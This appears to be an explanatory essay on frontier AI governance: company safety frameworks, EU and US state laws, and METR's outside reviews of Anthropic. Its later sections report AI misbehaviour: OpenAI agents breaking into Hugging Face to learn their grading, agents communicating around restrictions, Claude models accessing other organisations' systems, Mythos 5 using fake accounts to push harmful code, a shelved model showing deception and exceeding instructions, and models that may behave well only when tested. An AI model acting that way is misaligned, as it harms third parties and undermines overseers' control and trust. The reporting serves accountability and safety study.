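Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Campos had made the same complaint about Anthropic's policy in 2023. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet identified. The companies mostly addressed the risk of losing control of a model by describing research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use.

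The governance scores show little change in some practices that experts already supported in 2023, such as appointing a chief risk officer. The median score for this role was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar one in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

The low percentages partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and SaferAI's criteria came from a framework that Campos and colleagues had proposed themselves. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that SaferAI scored. The overall figure of 54% is a fairer target because it counts only commitments that at least one company had already made.

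The wording of the frameworks is a more serious problem than the scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide. A company that only promises to consider a pause keeps its promise whether it pauses or not. Such vague wording matters more now that several laws rely on the frameworks.

### What the laws require

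The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers that offer new models in the EU must publish a summary of the training data, about which most closed developers told the public very little in 2023. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

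A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but the act still applies to it. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore check what companies write, but the most detailed documents go to the EU and not to the public.

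California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. OpenAI's exit agreements had discouraged former staff from raising such concerns in public.

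The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a company's violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Violations of a precise framework are easier to identify than violations of a vague one, so the law could reward companies for writing vague ones. SB 53 does not require an independent auditor to check the contents of a framework.

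New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it too applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks but have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $300 million.

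Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state had required this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 have promised to hire auditors sooner, but that promise is voluntary.

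These laws make it easier to punish a company for failing to disclose safety information, and in some cases for making false statements, but they do less to establish whether a safeguard works. Until the Illinois audits begin, outsiders in the United States still mostly need a company's permission to examine its internal evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had more of that permission than most outsiders. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic gave METR a fuller version of its report than it published, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low.

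In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

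METR found the evidence in Anthropic's original report inadequate and wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on that report alone. It ultimately agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

Anthropic's next report, published in August, was 186 pages long. The company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developer did not intend, for instance by hiding mistakes or working around restrictions.

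Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the faults it knows about should do little harm, and that severe faults it has not noticed are very unlikely. Other claims concern the company's defences, such as monitoring, which it expects to catch or limit much of the remaining harm.

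Anthropic considers severe unnoticed faults "very unlikely" based on four kinds of evidence taken together: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately made models misaligned, a study of how it had trained the current models, and tests of those models. It considers the faults "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on any one kind alone.

This reasoning works only if the kinds of evidence are reasonably independent. Four independent checks that each miss a dangerous model a quarter of the time would all miss it once in 256 times, but if they shared a blind spot, they could all miss it nearly a quarter of the time. A model that recognises when it is being tested could create such a blind spot, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

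In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

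METR agreed mainly because the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such a model may be safe for now, but that reassurance will disappear as models improve. The Alignment Research Center's 2023 finding that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself had the same limitation. A conclusion based mainly on Anthropic's safeguards might have held for stronger models too.

Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They examined Anthropic's argument and the evidence it chose to include, not the company's systems. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

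### Better access and its limits

METR's staff have also tested some safeguards directly. In March 2026 one of them spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October, METR reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index had found that none of the developers it assessed had published a third-party evaluation of its safeguards.

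A broader pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might start operating outside their control. METR (2026) preferred regular company-wide assessments to checks made only at a model's release, which come too late if the model causes harm during testing or internal use.

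On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company computers and a place to work. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Anthropic can still remove confidential information, as it did from METR's November assessment of how far AI had accelerated the company's research. Anthropic said it withheld details that could help other developers move faster. But METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know how much was withheld, which they usually did not with the 2023 system cards.

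*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that even this access would not make METR a real check, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client.

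The criticism that METR lacks authority is persuasive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The criticism of METR's independence is also fair, although its published work suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR twice accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence inadequate, and it thought one of Anthropic's warning thresholds had plausibly been crossed, although the company had not said so.

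Outside access also creates risks. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. It believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information. Companies can reasonably ask how well an evaluator protects what it learns, especially one that works with several competitors.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) raised a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's profit because there is already an agreed way to calculate it, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what to measure as well as whether the company measured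 it correctly.

### Safety tests that reached real systems

Several failures in 2026 revealed weaknesses that no framework or system card had shown. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes this and other cases, including one in which agents used an old website to communicate with each other despite restrictions.

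The test itself caused the harm, although companies often describe tests as a safeguard. OpenAI had not yet decided whether to release the agents' work to customers, so outsiders had no release decision to review. A rule that applies only at product launch would not have prevented the break-in.

Anthropic reported similar problems in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left them online. The same outside partner had built all four tests. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

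Anthropic says it first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's request thus helped expose a gap in Anthropic's own investigation before METR had reviewed anything.

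Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This makes a large undiscovered problem less likely, but Anthropic used its own model to judge how its models behaved. An outside evaluator could test the search by hiding a few known incidents among the records and counting how many it found.

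Independent testers can also fail to contain the model they are testing. While the British government's AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only in tests could be more dangerous than one that misbehaves openly. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Better access alone does not solve this problem, since a model may mislead its developer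 as well as outsiders.

Some safeguards failed unnoticed. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters it relied on to limit chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so even completely honest earlier documents could not have mentioned it. Only regular checks that the safeguard was running would have revealed the gap sooner.

On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the Hugging Face break-in with a US Senate subcommittee and said policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*,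 2026).

The lawsuit may eventually produce evidence that OpenAI did not choose to publish, as *Musk v. OpenAI* did. Incident reports may be less useful for cases like this, because under SB 53 a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls counts only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. A developer therefore might not have to tell the state that its model broke into another company's computers.

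### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it also went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

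This decision is better evidence than anything in OpenAI's safety framework that the company's internal checks can stop a product. OpenAI decided not to launch a model it could have sold, whereas Google launched Bard in 2023 after its reviewers advised against it. The decision also suggests that OpenAI's tests can detect at least some kinds of bad behaviour before customers encounter them.

The decision to cancel the launch does not let outsiders judge how much risk OpenAI considers too much for release. The company ran the tests and set the standard that the model failed. It confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. California requires a public report when a developer releases a new model, not when it decides against a release. Cancelling a launch also does not remove the risks of using a model inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wanted internal development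 to be safe too.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. OpenAI may have corrected the deception, or it may have trained the new model to pass the tests that the earlier one failed. To tell which, an outside evaluator would need access to both models, as well as tests that OpenAI had not used in training.
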